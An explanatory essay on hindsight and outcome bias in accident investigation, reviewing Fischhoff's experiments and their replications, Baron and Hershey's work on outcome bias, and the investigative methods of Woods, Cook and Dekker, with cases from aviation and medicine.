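# Outcome and hindsight bias in accident investigation: Fischhoff, Dekker, Woods and Cook

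## How knowing the outcome changes judgment: Fischhoff's experiments

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse depending on how it turned out. Both matter in accident investigation, because an inquiry usually starts only after something has gone wrong. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, remarked that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policy decisions that turn out well. Investigators therefore know the outcome from the first day, but the pilots, nurses or engineers under review did not know it when they acted.

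*Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) uses a surgical case to distinguish hindsight bias from outcome bias. A surgeon performs a risky operation and the patient dies. Reviewers show hindsight bias if they exaggerate how foreseeable the death was. They show outcome bias if they think less of the decision to operate, or of the surgeon, because the patient died. One bias can occur without the other. For example, a reviewer may accept that the risk was small and that the surgeon had estimated it correctly, but still judge the decision more harshly because the patient died.

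The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalled in an interview (Klein, Hegarty and Fischhoff, 2017) that he began his work on hindsight in Israel in the early 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky were starting their research programme on judgment. The safety researchers David Woods, who studies how people work with complex technology, and Richard Cook, an anaesthetist, later made his results central to *Behind Human Error*, which they wrote with colleagues. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, joined them for the second edition and wrote a *Field Guide* for investigators. Woods, Cook and Dekker all treat "human error" as the start of an inquiry. Their case rests partly on the psychological claim that knowing the outcome distorts a reviewer's judgment, and that the reviewer cannot simply put that knowledge aside.

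### The 1975 experiments

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a health-care quality journal in 2003) describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, each student read a passage of about 150 words on an event whose outcome they were unlikely to know. Fischhoff used four events: a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two cases from psychotherapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes.

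Fischhoff randomly assigned each student to one of five groups. The Before group read only the passage. Each of the four After groups also read a sentence presenting a different one of the four outcomes as true. Only one outcome had really occurred, so three of the After groups read a false sentence. All the students then gave the four outcomes probabilities totaling 100%, based on the passage, and rated the relevance of each fact in it on a seven-point scale.

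The Gurkha passage contains evidence for either side. There were only about 12,000 Gurkhas, but they were brave and the terrain suited their raids. The older British commanders knew only war in the plains, and British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The table gives the average estimates by the English-speaking students, with twenty students in each group.

| Outcome | Before group | Group told that this outcome happened | Odds multiplied by |
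|---|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% | 2.6 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 2.3 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 2.6 |

The last column converts the probabilities into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For a British victory, the Before odds are 0.338/0.662, or 0.51, and the After odds are 0.572/0.428, or 1.34. Dividing the After odds by the Before odds gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, which is in effect the weight the students gave to the news that the British had won.

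Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with different events and classes, which gave him 24 comparisons of this kind. The estimate rose in all 24, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. The likelihood ratios ran from 1.2 to 3.5 and averaged 1.96, so the odds roughly doubled. The odds tended to rise most for the outcomes that had seemed least likely. He named the tendency to see reported outcomes as having been relatively inevitable "creeping determinism". The inevitability was only relative, since just 2.1% of the After students put the reported outcome at 100%.

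Knowing the outcome also changed how relevant the facts seemed. Hebrew-speaking students rated the relevance of the fact that British officers learned caution only after reverses at 5.78 when told the British had won and 4.11 when told the Gurkhas had won, compared with 4.28 in the Before group. This may be the more troubling result for accident work, because investigators already know the outcome when they choose a few facts out of thousands for a timeline.

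The first experiment alone does not prove a bias. The After students had one more piece of information, and Fischhoff conceded that they might have learned something from it. In his other two experiments, he therefore asked questions to which knowing the outcome was irrelevant.

In Experiment 2, 80 students were told an outcome for each passage and asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome still exceeded the Before estimates in 13 of 16 cases, by 9.2 points on average. The instruction to ignore the outcome removed little of the 10.8-point effect, and the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant.

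This experiment has two weaknesses. Fischhoff took its Before figures from Experiment 1, so the students he compared had not been randomly assigned to their groups, and for two of the four events the Before students attended a different university. The Gurkha passage also gave a weak result. The estimate for a British victory rose only from 29.4% to 29.8%, and two of the other three estimates fell. The average rise across its four outcomes was about one percentage point, compared with about twelve for the other passages. Fischhoff could find no explanation for this except sampling error.

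Experiment 3, which had its own Before group, comes closest to an investigator's task. Its 94 students guessed how other students, who had not known the outcome, had answered. Those told an outcome guessed higher probabilities for it than the Before group did in 14 of 16 cases, by 8.7 points on average. This time the Gurkha passage showed the usual effect, with the figure for a British victory rising from 26.4% to 39.4%, which supports the sampling-error explanation.

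People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the chances of fifteen possible events on each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later they asked the same students, who had not been warned, to reproduce their figures. For events the students believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three months or more. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is hard to tell from chance.

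These errors made the outcomes seem less surprising than the students' original predictions implied. Students later thought that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance of happening had occurred. But they thought that hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30% had occurred. Fischhoff and Beyth speculated that someone who remembers so few surprises has little reason to change how they predict.

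### Why outcome knowledge has this effect

Fischhoff favoured a simple explanation: when people hear the outcome, they immediately absorb it into what they already know about the event and reinterpret the facts until the whole makes sense. He also considered that people might reason backward from the outcome, which hides the wrong turnings as solving a maze from the exit does, or that they might start from a probability of 100% and lower it too little. Absorption best explained why the students didn't notice any change. He thought making sense of the past takes so little effort that people may not realise they have done it.

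A later review, *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), attributes the bias partly to "knowledge updating", in which new information strengthens whatever in memory agrees with it and leaves the rest inactive. It cites an experiment by Carli in which people read about a romantic encounter. A week later, those whose version ended in rape misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted the ending. The review also lists motives as causes, including the wish to see the world as orderly and the wish to escape blame.

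Recent experiments suggest that hindsight bias can occur without knowledge of the outcome in question. In *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021) had 292 people estimate the populations of countries. Relevant feedback, whether direct or indirect, led to hindsight bias, while irrelevant feedback or none did not. Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) found the bias when people learned the values of other objects in the same domain, along with better estimates for new objects. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) followed up on that finding with a conceptual replication, *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*. On this account, hindsight bias is a by-product of learning, because the change in knowledge that improves later estimates also biases the memory of earlier ones.

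The account is compatible with Fischhoff's, since absorbing an outcome is a form of learning, but it makes the bias look less like carelessness. If it is right, an investigator may find it harder to recover the view of someone who had not studied the accident precisely because he or she has studied it thoroughly. Extending the account from country populations to accidents is still an inference, however, because populations are figures that can be checked and that follow regional patterns, while an accident is a single event.

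### Do the results hold up?

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 study, one successful and two failed.

The successful replication, by Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Experiment 2 with 890 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.60. This means the two groups' averages differ by 0.60 standard deviations, so the average member of the group with outcome knowledge gives a higher estimate than about 73% of the group without it. In a second study, the same team repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff with 608 participants. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists the effect in this second study as 0.40.

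Gilad Feldman, a co-author of the successful replication, belongs to a team that repeats classic studies with students in Hong Kong. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 of 28 of the team's replications succeeded. The team had promised that these replications would have at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

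The failed replications are by Pinto (2024) and by Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), who ran a preregistered study of 431 Brazilians. Seda and colleagues also repeated Experiment 2. They found no significant difference between judgments made with and without outcome knowledge, and the pooled effect across all their comparisons was d = 0.12. Their abstract gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which probably contains a misprint, because such an interval should be nearly symmetric around the estimate. The interval therefore can't be used to tell whether the pooled effect differs from zero.

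These two failures to replicate may rest on some or all of the same participants. Both projects repeated the 1975 study, added measures of depressive symptoms, and reported the null result in nearly identical wording. Until the researchers clarify this, it is safer to count one failure.

Sample size alone does not explain that failure. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly among five groups, as the original design suggests, each comparison had about a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 0.60 and about a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. The Brazilian result is therefore evidence against an effect as large as the one Chen and colleagues found, at least in that population and with those translated passages, but it is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect.

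The case for hindsight bias extends beyond these passages. Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject, from medical diagnosis to labour disputes. In his retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings, though he has an obvious stake in the answer. He lists safety engineering among the fields that have implicated the bias in practical problems.

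Blank, Kieslich and colleagues now think that the generality of hindsight bias "has been overestimated", as quoted in Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. For *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (2026), they asked 351 presenters of conference posters how expected their results had been. Researchers who commit to a plan in advance should be less prone to the bias, but the correlation between preregistration and expectedness was close to zero (−0.01). The study tested a supposed remedy and relied on the presenters' own reports, so it cannot show that the bias is absent. An investigator can reasonably expect knowledge of the outcome to push judgments toward it, but has no fixed figure for correcting them.

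### Judging the decision by its result

Fischhoff measured beliefs about likelihood. Baron and Hershey tested whether outcomes also change people's judgments of decisions, and they told people the odds so that beliefs about likelihood could not explain any effect. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that stops him working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

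Twenty undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and were told to judge the thinking behind each one. They gave the physician's decision to operate an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all matched pairs, ratings were 0.70 higher after good outcomes than after bad ones. Nearly half the pairs received equal ratings, partly because the students saw both versions and remembered their earlier answers. The experimenters questioned eight students afterwards. Seven said that the outcome should not count, but those seven still showed the bias.

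Participants judging a medical case may suspect that the physician knew more than they were told, so Baron and Hershey turned to gambles. In one, a man gave up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30, and the ratings averaged 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Even the result of the option he had turned down affected the ratings.

Their last experiment included cases in which the less sensible decision had the better outcome. A fellow student draws two cards for both of you, and each red card pays $20. She draws the first from a deck of unknown composition and the second from an ordinary deck. Switching decks was sensible if her first card was black, but if it was red she had a reason to stay. After two red cards, 13 people became more willing to let her decide for them and one became less willing. After two black cards, 3 became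 more willing and 12 less willing.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one version. Participants had to state the 8% risk correctly before continuing. Their ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure (d = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). These effects are larger than those in the original, but the comparison is rough because the design changed. The study also used only one scenario. It had no group that wasn't told the outcome, so the results don't show how much of the difference was credit for success and how much was blame for failure.

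Unlike in the original study, only 44 of 705 participants in the replication said that outcomes should not count in evaluating a decision. Those 44 still showed the bias (d = 0.64), but the great majority of participants were applying a standard they endorsed. An investigator who wants to judge a decision apart from its result therefore cannot assume that the report's readers accept that aim.

Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch tested whether outcome bias depends on hindsight bias by surveying 282 people in Britain and Germany shortly after the 2012 London Olympics. People who thought the Games were a success rated the decision to award them to London more highly. People who thought that success was foreseeable also rated the decision more highly, but this separate effect did not explain the first. The data are correlations about a sporting event, but they suggest that a reviewer who has corrected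 for hindsight bias by restoring the original uncertainty may still mark a decision down for its result.

### When a result is legitimate evidence

Fischhoff and Beyth accept that an outcome is sometimes evidence that should change a person's estimate of the odds. They imagine an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls, from which someone has drawn two red and two blue, replacing each ball after drawing it. A person who began by thinking every mixture equally likely would put the chance of blue on the next draw at 50%. If that draw is blue, their estimate for the following one should rise to 4/7, or 57%. In the same way, a crash can properly raise an estimate of how dangerous a procedure is. Where the odds are already well known, as with an ordinary deck of cards, one more result should not change the estimate.

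An outcome can also be evidence of what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey distinguish information that only the actor had, information that only the judge has, and information that both share. When a judge knows little about what the actor knew, a bad outcome is reasonable initial evidence of a bad decision, and they give space-shuttle accidents as an example. The evidence is stronger if the actor has a motive to mislead the inquiry. It becomes less useful as interviews, recordings and documents establish what the actor knew. Once the judge has all the actor's information, the outcome adds nothing about the quality of the decision, and any weight the judge still gives it is outcome bias. Baron and Hershey deliberately gave the judges in their experiments all the actor's information.

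Baron and Hershey allow that punishing people more severely for worse consequences can make sense as a general rule, because it is usually hard to find out what someone knew. Their argument applies to penalties, and a worse outcome still does not make the original decision worse.

According to Roese and Vohs, knowledge gained from an outcome is useful for acting now and planning ahead, but it leads to error when people use it to judge someone who could not have had it. They describe a malpractice suit over a tumour that a physician failed to detect on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A second physician, with a later X-ray on which the tumour is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have seen it. The later X-ray is a sound reason to treat the patient now, but the first physician did not have it when reading the earlier one.

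## Judging a decision apart from its result: Behind Human Error

A reviewer who sets aside the later X-ray still needs something other than the result to judge whether the first physician read the earlier one properly. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen, Cook and Nadine Sarter (1994) tried to work out what that could be. Sarter studies how pilots work with cockpit automation. They wrote the book as a report for a US military centre on ergonomics, and Dekker joined them for the second edition in 2010.

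Surveys in many industries attribute about three-quarters of incidents to human error, and many engineers and managers conclude that people are the unreliable part of the system. Woods and colleagues point out that each attribution is a judgment, made by someone who already knew the outcome, that a person's action was faulty and led to it. Counting these judgments can't show that they were right.

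### Why inquiries stop at the sharp end

*Behind Human Error* uses the terms "sharp end" and "blunt end", which come from the psychologist James Reason. People at the sharp end, such as pilots, nurses and control-room operators, are in direct contact with the hazardous process. The blunt end consists of the organisations that equip, direct and constrain them, including managers, designers, regulators and insurers. Woods and colleagues give four reasons why inquiries so often stop at the people at the sharp end.

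One is that operators are nearly always close by when a large system fails. The few people at its sharp end, such as a captain, a nurse or a controller, are easy to identify, and their employers have usually made them formally responsible for its safety.

Tracing the causes back past the operator is also hard, because an investigator has to reconstruct in detail what the operator noticed, knew and was trying to do. Most investigators instead work backward from the outcome until they reach someone whose action looks wrong in hindsight.

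The third reason operators get the blame is that they usually perform so well. They catch and correct most problems before they cause harm, so failures are rare and the public comes to believe the system is safe by design. Woods and colleagues cite a study of flight operations on aircraft carriers, where by most measures failures should have been far more common than they were.

Finally, hindsight makes the right choice look obvious. Once reviewers know which warning mattered, the operator seems to have ignored it. *Behind Human Error* describes this as the greatest obstacle to evaluating human performance in complex systems, and it is the only one of the four reasons that the text supports with experiments.

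Even a reviewer free of hindsight bias would have to choose among causes. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, argue that an accident in a complex system needs several small failures, each necessary but only jointly sufficient. Many of these exist in the organisation long before the accident. The 1994 book uses a fire to show how people choose among such conditions. When a dropped cigarette starts a fire, people call the cigarette the cause and treat the oxygen in the air as background. They would call the oxygen the cause if the fire broke out in a laboratory that was meant to be kept free of it.

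Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* adds that everything practitioners do is a gamble, because they act before they know the result. After an accident, reviewers recognise the gamble and call it a poor one, but they seldom notice that the successes were gambles too.

### Local rationality

Woods and Cook want investigators to start from local rationality, the principle that people's actions made sense to them given their knowledge, attention and goals at the time. This principle adapts Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. People use what they know to pursue their goals, but they notice only some of the data, recall only some of their knowledge, and often have conflicting goals, so an action can be rational in this sense and still be wrong.

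Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, describe an elderly patient with heart failure who needed emergency surgery to remove a clot from an artery in the arm. The anaesthetist seems to have believed that the patient's blood volume was high, as it often is in heart failure. In fact it was low, because a diuretic given in the emergency room and very high blood sugar had made the patient pass a lot of urine. When the anaesthetist gave a drug to lower the patient's high blood pressure, the pressure fell much further than intended. The patient survived, but tests later showed that a heart attack had occurred in either the emergency room or the operating room.

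Other anaesthesiologists who reviewed the case thought that the circumstances should have prompted questions about fluid volume, and then closer monitoring. But the physicians who saw the patient first had apparently missed the same thing, and treating the high blood pressure was reasonable for someone who believed that the fluid volume was high. To prevent a repetition, an investigator would have to ask why several trained people held that belief, rather than stop at a finding of human error.

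### Outcome failures and process defects

People use "error" both for a bad result and for a bad way of working. Woods and colleagues call the first an outcome failure, a change for the worse in consequences that people in the field can usually observe directly, such as an unplanned admission to intensive care. They call the second a process defect, a departure from a stated standard for handling a problem, whatever the result. For example, operators might fail to check that all the safety systems came on after a reactor shut down.

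A process defect generally raises the risk of an outcome failure, but either can occur without the other. A physician may treat a trauma victim correctly and still lose the patient because the injuries were too severe. A pilot may select the wrong autopilot mode, notice it and recover. The book also describes an airliner that caught fire shortly after take-off in 1991. The crew had to sort through 54 warning messages, many of them contradictory. They suspected an engine that was working normally, and learned of the fire only when air traffic control told them as they rolled down the runway after landing. Everyone got out safely, although the crew had misunderstood what was wrong.

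A bad result may be only weak evidence of a bad decision, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one medical decision in ten has a process defect, which doubles the risk of death from 8% to 16%. Out of 1,000 decisions, the 100 defective ones lead to 16 deaths and the 900 sound ones to 72. A death raises the probability of a defect from 10% to 18% (16 of 88), so a reviewer who inferred a defect from every death would be wrong more than four times out of five.

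*Behind Human Error* quotes Abraham Lincoln, who expected to be judged by results. He said in 1864 that if events proved him wrong, "ten angels swearing I was right would make no difference".

### Three standards for judging a process

Woods and colleagues insist that anyone who says a decision process was flawed must state the standard they are using. They consider three standards and do not think any one of them will settle every case.

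A normative model describes in detail how a task should be done. The laws of probability provide one for Baron and Hershey's card decks. Where such a model exists, people can use it to judge a decision clearly, whatever the result. But building one requires nearly complete knowledge of how the system works, which people rarely have when the system is complex and dangerous. Laboratory models may also leave out time pressure or assume unlimited attention.

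Written procedures are easier to find. They usually predate the event, so the outcome can't have influenced them, and any reader can compare them with what people did. But they leave much unsaid. One anaesthesia rule forbids starting until the patient has been "properly prepared", and a nuclear emergency rule tells operators to stop all "unnecessary" pumps. Someone has to decide what those words mean in each case, and a reviewer who decides afterwards may be influenced by the outcome. Procedures can also ignore conflicts between safety and efficiency. Unions exploit this when they work to rule, following every rule exactly until the operation no longer functions.

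A simulator study by Sarter and Woods shows how hard it can be to apply this standard. They designed a flight in which airline crews would lose one engine and two hydraulic systems. One fuel tank contained too little fuel, and the crew could not tell because its gauge was broken. All but one of the crews followed standard fuel management and ran into the planned failures. In the other crew, when the flight engineer learned that the gauge would not work during the flight, he chose a non-standard way of feeding fuel to the engines in case anything else went wrong, which prevented all the later problems.

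He made an error by the standard of written procedures, but he got a better result than everyone else. Praising him for the result would be outcome bias in his favour, because he did not know that the tank was short of fuel. Woods and colleagues note that he might have mishandled the less familiar method, or missed a side effect that exposed the aircraft to other trouble. A fair judgment depends on whether the precaution was sensible for someone who knew only that a gauge had failed.

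The neutral observer criterion, which De Keyser and Woods proposed in 1990, addresses that question. The investigator asks similar practitioners how they would read the situation at various points in the incident, what they would expect to happen next, and what they would do. The investigator then checks whether the path the people involved took seems plausible to these observers. The aim is to find the range of reasonable responses, so the flight engineer could meet the criterion even though the other crews acted differently.

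This standard accounts for dilemmas that procedures leave out, and it suits fast-moving work that outsiders understand poorly. But the observers need the same kind of expertise as the people under review, and knowing the outcome can bias their answers. A whole profession can also share a bad habit, so an action that most practitioners would have taken may still have been unsafe.

Woods and colleagues illustrate the criterion with the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992. A mode error seems to have contributed. Such errors happen when the same action or display means different things in different settings and the user loses track of the setting. On the usual reconstruction, the crew entered digits intended as a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated them as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. Airbus's director of flight safety said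 that human engineering could not work "if the human does not want to read what is presented to him".

After the crash, people in the aviation industry pointed to several earlier incidents in which other crews had made similar mode errors. In at least one, the aircraft began an unexpectedly rapid descent, and a ground proximity alarm alerted the crew, who broke off the approach. Woods and colleagues conclude that the design left crews vulnerable to the error.

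The earlier incidents are good evidence against the idea that the Strasbourg crew was uniquely careless. But they are weaker evidence than a planned use of the criterion would provide, because people identified them only after the crash. They also don't show how often crews used the same controls without confusion.

### Do practitioners judge by the result?

The neutral observer criterion relies on practitioners to judge their peers, so it matters how well they do this when they know the outcome. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested 112 practising anaesthesiologists on 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. For each case they wrote a second version, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent, or the reverse. They divided the versions at random into two sets and gave them to the anaesthesiologists,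 who did not know the purpose of the study and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was worse. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. Woods and colleagues overstate the result when they write that judges consistently rated care as substandard after bad outcomes and up to standard after neutral ones. Six pairs showed no significant effect of this kind, and none of the outcomes was neutral. The size of the effect is more striking because the study compared bad outcomes with worse ones.

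In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) added a group that did not learn the outcome. They asked 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, to rate the care in four cases, and randomly varied whether the doctors read a good outcome, a bad one or none. For three of the cases, the table gives the share of doctors who rated the care as adequate.

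| Case, with the quality of care the researchers intended | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

The middle column helps separate blame from credit. In the abdominal pain case, nearly all the difference was blame for the bad outcome. In the chest pain case, most of it was credit for the good one, so a lucky result made poor care look better. In the fourth case, a headache treated with excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. The doctors' years of experience did not affect their ratings. Only about a fifth of the emergency physicians invited took part, so the respondents may not be typical.

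Studies of pilots also find outcome bias, though there is some dispute about how strongly it affects their judgments. In a 2016 experiment, Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey asked pilots to rate other pilots' decisions to fly in doubtful weather. A digest in The Psychologist reported that the pilots rated identical decisions much more harshly when the flight ended in disaster.

Perezgonzalez (2016), in *Sorry to say, but pilots' decisions were not irrational*, objected that this made pilots sound more biased than the data showed. Pilots who read about a safe flight and pilots who did not learn the outcome both gave average ratings equivalent to "don't know". Those who read about a crash gave lower ratings, but only as low as "somewhat poor". Perezgonzalez had co-supervised the doctoral thesis behind the study, and accepted that his criticisms might also apply to him.

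His point about the size of the shift is fair, and "much more harshly" overstates it. But a shift in the crash group alone is still outcome bias, and investigators usually study crashes. He also argues that looking at where ratings fall on the scale is better than comparing groups. That works for his criticism of another experiment in the same paper, in which pilots estimated visibility, because the researchers knew the true figure. A decision has no true rating, so comparison with a group that doesn't know the outcome is the best test available.

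*Understanding the past* (Walmsley and Gilbey, 2019) found that pilots judged events leading to a close call very similarly to events that ended well. This matters for the Strasbourg precursors because an airline whose pilots treat near misses as successes may learn little from them. In a second study, pilots who had read a flight report overestimated how likely they would have been to predict the flight's outcome, particularly when it had crashed.

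Paz Goncalves Martins, Köbrich and colleagues (2023), in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, asked sixty instrument-rated pilots to evaluate weather-related decisions in four scenarios, such as landing in freezing rain without a report on braking conditions. According to Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, pilots rated a decision as better and less risky when it turned out well, and were more likely to say they would make the same choice. Pilots with more than 2,000 hours in command showed the bias as much as the others. With only sixty pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience.

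All these participants judged short written cases. Reviewers in a real investigation have far more information about what the people involved knew, which might weaken the bias, but they are also dealing with real deaths and injuries, which might strengthen it.

### What reduces the bias

Telling people to ignore the outcome did little to reduce hindsight bias in Fischhoff's experiments, and Woods and colleagues report that warning people about the bias does not seem to help either. Strongly discrediting the outcome information can work, but an investigator can hardly do that when reviewers know a crash happened. The most successful method has been to make people consider alternatives. Participants in some experiments explained how each possible outcome could have occurred, and in others they listed reasons for and against each one. An investigator could do the same by writing out how the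 decisions under review might have led to an uneventful flight.

These methods address hindsight bias but may leave outcome bias in place. The Dutch study points to a more direct remedy, asking reviewers for their judgment before they learn the outcome. But being asked to review a decision already suggests that something went wrong.

A recent experiment appears to contradict the finding that instructions do little. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (2025), recruited 52 first-year psychology students and 49 psychologists and psychiatrists who worked with offenders. Everyone read half a page about a man who had murdered his mother and rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, the risk of reoffending he posed when he was released. One group received no further information, another learned that he had later committed a violent offence, and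 a third learned the same thing but was told to disregard it because no one could have known it at the time.

| Average risk rating | Outcome not given | Outcome given | Outcome given, with instruction to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 78 | 64 |
| Experts | 45 | 50 | 45 |

The instruction seems to have removed most of the effect in students, and the experts showed no significant bias even without it. But each group had only 13 to 22 people. Given the standard errors that Weber and colleagues report, the bias left in students after the instruction could plausibly be anything from zero to about 18 points, and the experts' bias without the instruction could be as large as 20.

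The comparison also has the same weakness as Fischhoff's first experiment. The students who learned of the later offence without any instruction had no reason to ignore it, so some of their higher ratings may have been sensible inference, and the instruction may partly have worked by making the question clearer. An investigator can easily tell reviewers exactly which moment they are judging and what was unknown then, but the study is too small to show that this would be enough to prevent the bias, or that expertise protects people from it.

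### Does local rationality excuse everything?

Woods and colleagues hold that some assessments and actions are clearly erroneous, even if they made sense to people at the time. Investigators assume local rationality to find out how the error could have happened, which is a separate question from whether anyone deserves punishment. In the anaesthesia case, an investigator can accept the reviewers' opinion that the patient needed more fluid and still ask what made the opposite belief convincing. Without an answer, the hospital can do little except tell its staff to be more careful.

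The reply meets the objection, but it leaves the principle open to misuse. With enough imagination, an investigator can find beliefs and goals that would make almost any action reasonable. A plausible story explains an action only if there is evidence, from recordings, documents or interviews, that the person had those beliefs and goals.

Woods and colleagues also apply the principle to people at the blunt end, such as managers and designers. They too work with limited knowledge and conflicting goals, so an inquiry that replaces "operator error" with "management error" or "designer error" has still stopped too early.

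## Reconstructing what people saw at the time: Dekker's Field Guide

An investigator who wants to show what someone believed during an accident has to work it out from recordings, documents and interviews. Sidney Dekker described a way to do this in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002). The first half of the book explains how investigators end up judging people, and the second half gives a method for avoiding it. His journal article *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002) covers the same method more briefly.

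Dekker retitled the second edition (2006) *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*. For the third (2014), he put "human error" in quotation marks, which fits his view that it is a label people apply afterwards. The later editions also cover running safety departments and building a safety culture, but the advice on hindsight stayed much the same.

### The old view and the new view

In what Dekker calls the old view, or the "bad apple theory", human error causes accidents in otherwise safe systems, so the remedy is to discipline or retrain those responsible, tighten procedures, or automate the work. In the new view, error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system, linked to people's tools, tasks and organisation. Because safety is not built into the system, people have to create it as they work, while also trying to save money and keep to schedule.

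One of Dekker's examples is about spoilers, the wing panels that help an aircraft brake after landing. On many aircraft the pilots have to arm them with a lever, and procedures tell them to wait until the landing gear has locked into place, which can take half a minute on an older aircraft. By then the crew are busy with the wing flaps and the approach, and many aircraft have no warning that the spoilers are not armed. An investigator who concludes only that the pilots forgot will miss these conditions, and the next crew will face them too.

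Dekker overstates his case when he writes that human error "is not a cause of failure". He shares Woods and Cook's view that an accident happens only when several factors combine. By that standard, forgetting the spoilers is as much a cause of a runway overrun as the slow landing gear is. A more defensible claim is that finding the error does not complete the explanation.

Dekker writes that most people involved in accident research support the new view. He is more worried about investigators who accept it in principle but then go back to blaming individuals, because they are short of time and money or because a deeper inquiry would be politically unwelcome.

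### Four reactions to failure

In 2001 a US Navy submarine surfaced rapidly near Hawaii during a demonstration for civilians and sank a Japanese fishing vessel, killing nine people. Sixteen visitors had crowded into the control room, the crew had hurried the periscope check, and important sonar equipment was not working. At a hearing, an admiral said he would like to punch the submarine's commander "for not taking more time". Dekker uses the case to introduce four reactions that make an accident harder to understand. Each has typical wording that an investigator can look for in a draft report.

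| Reaction | What the investigator does | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | Looks back from a known outcome and treats what proved important as obvious | "The crew should have known they were in open descent mode" |
| Proximal | Concentrates on the people closest to the accident in time and place | "The cause was the controller's clearance to flight level 200" |
| Counterfactual | Describes what people could have done to prevent it | "The airplane could have overcome the windshear if ..." |
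| Judgmental | Measures people against what they ought to have done | "The crew failed to recognise a mode shift" |

The flight-level example comes from a meeting about two aircraft that had flown too close together. Some air traffic controllers wanted to name the last clearance as the cause. A colleague replied that the solution would then be to never clear that airline to flight level 200 again.

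The categories overlap, and Dekker has divided them differently over time. In 2002 he put "should have" under judgmental reactions. *Containing Your Reactions to Failure*, a chapter of the third edition, includes it in the definition of counterfactual reactions. *They Should Have …*, a chapter of the second edition, treats even "they didn't" as a counterfactual. That is too broad for an editing rule, because a report sometimes has to record that a crew did not extend the flaps. It is better to treat these phrases as a prompt to check whether the report explains the behaviour elsewhere.

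### The view from inside the tunnel

Dekker draws an accident as a winding tunnel. An investigator standing outside can see every bend and where the tunnel ends. The people inside could see only what was around them, and they influenced events without knowing the outcome. Dekker asks investigators to look from the inside.

He uses this picture to criticise the phrase "loss of situation awareness", which accident reports often give as a cause. On his graph, one line shows what the investigator now knows and a lower line shows what the crew apparently knew. In his account, "loss of situation awareness" is just a name for the gap between the two lines. Investigators nearly always know more than the crew did, so they can find such a gap in almost any accident, and naming it does not explain why the crew saw things as they did.

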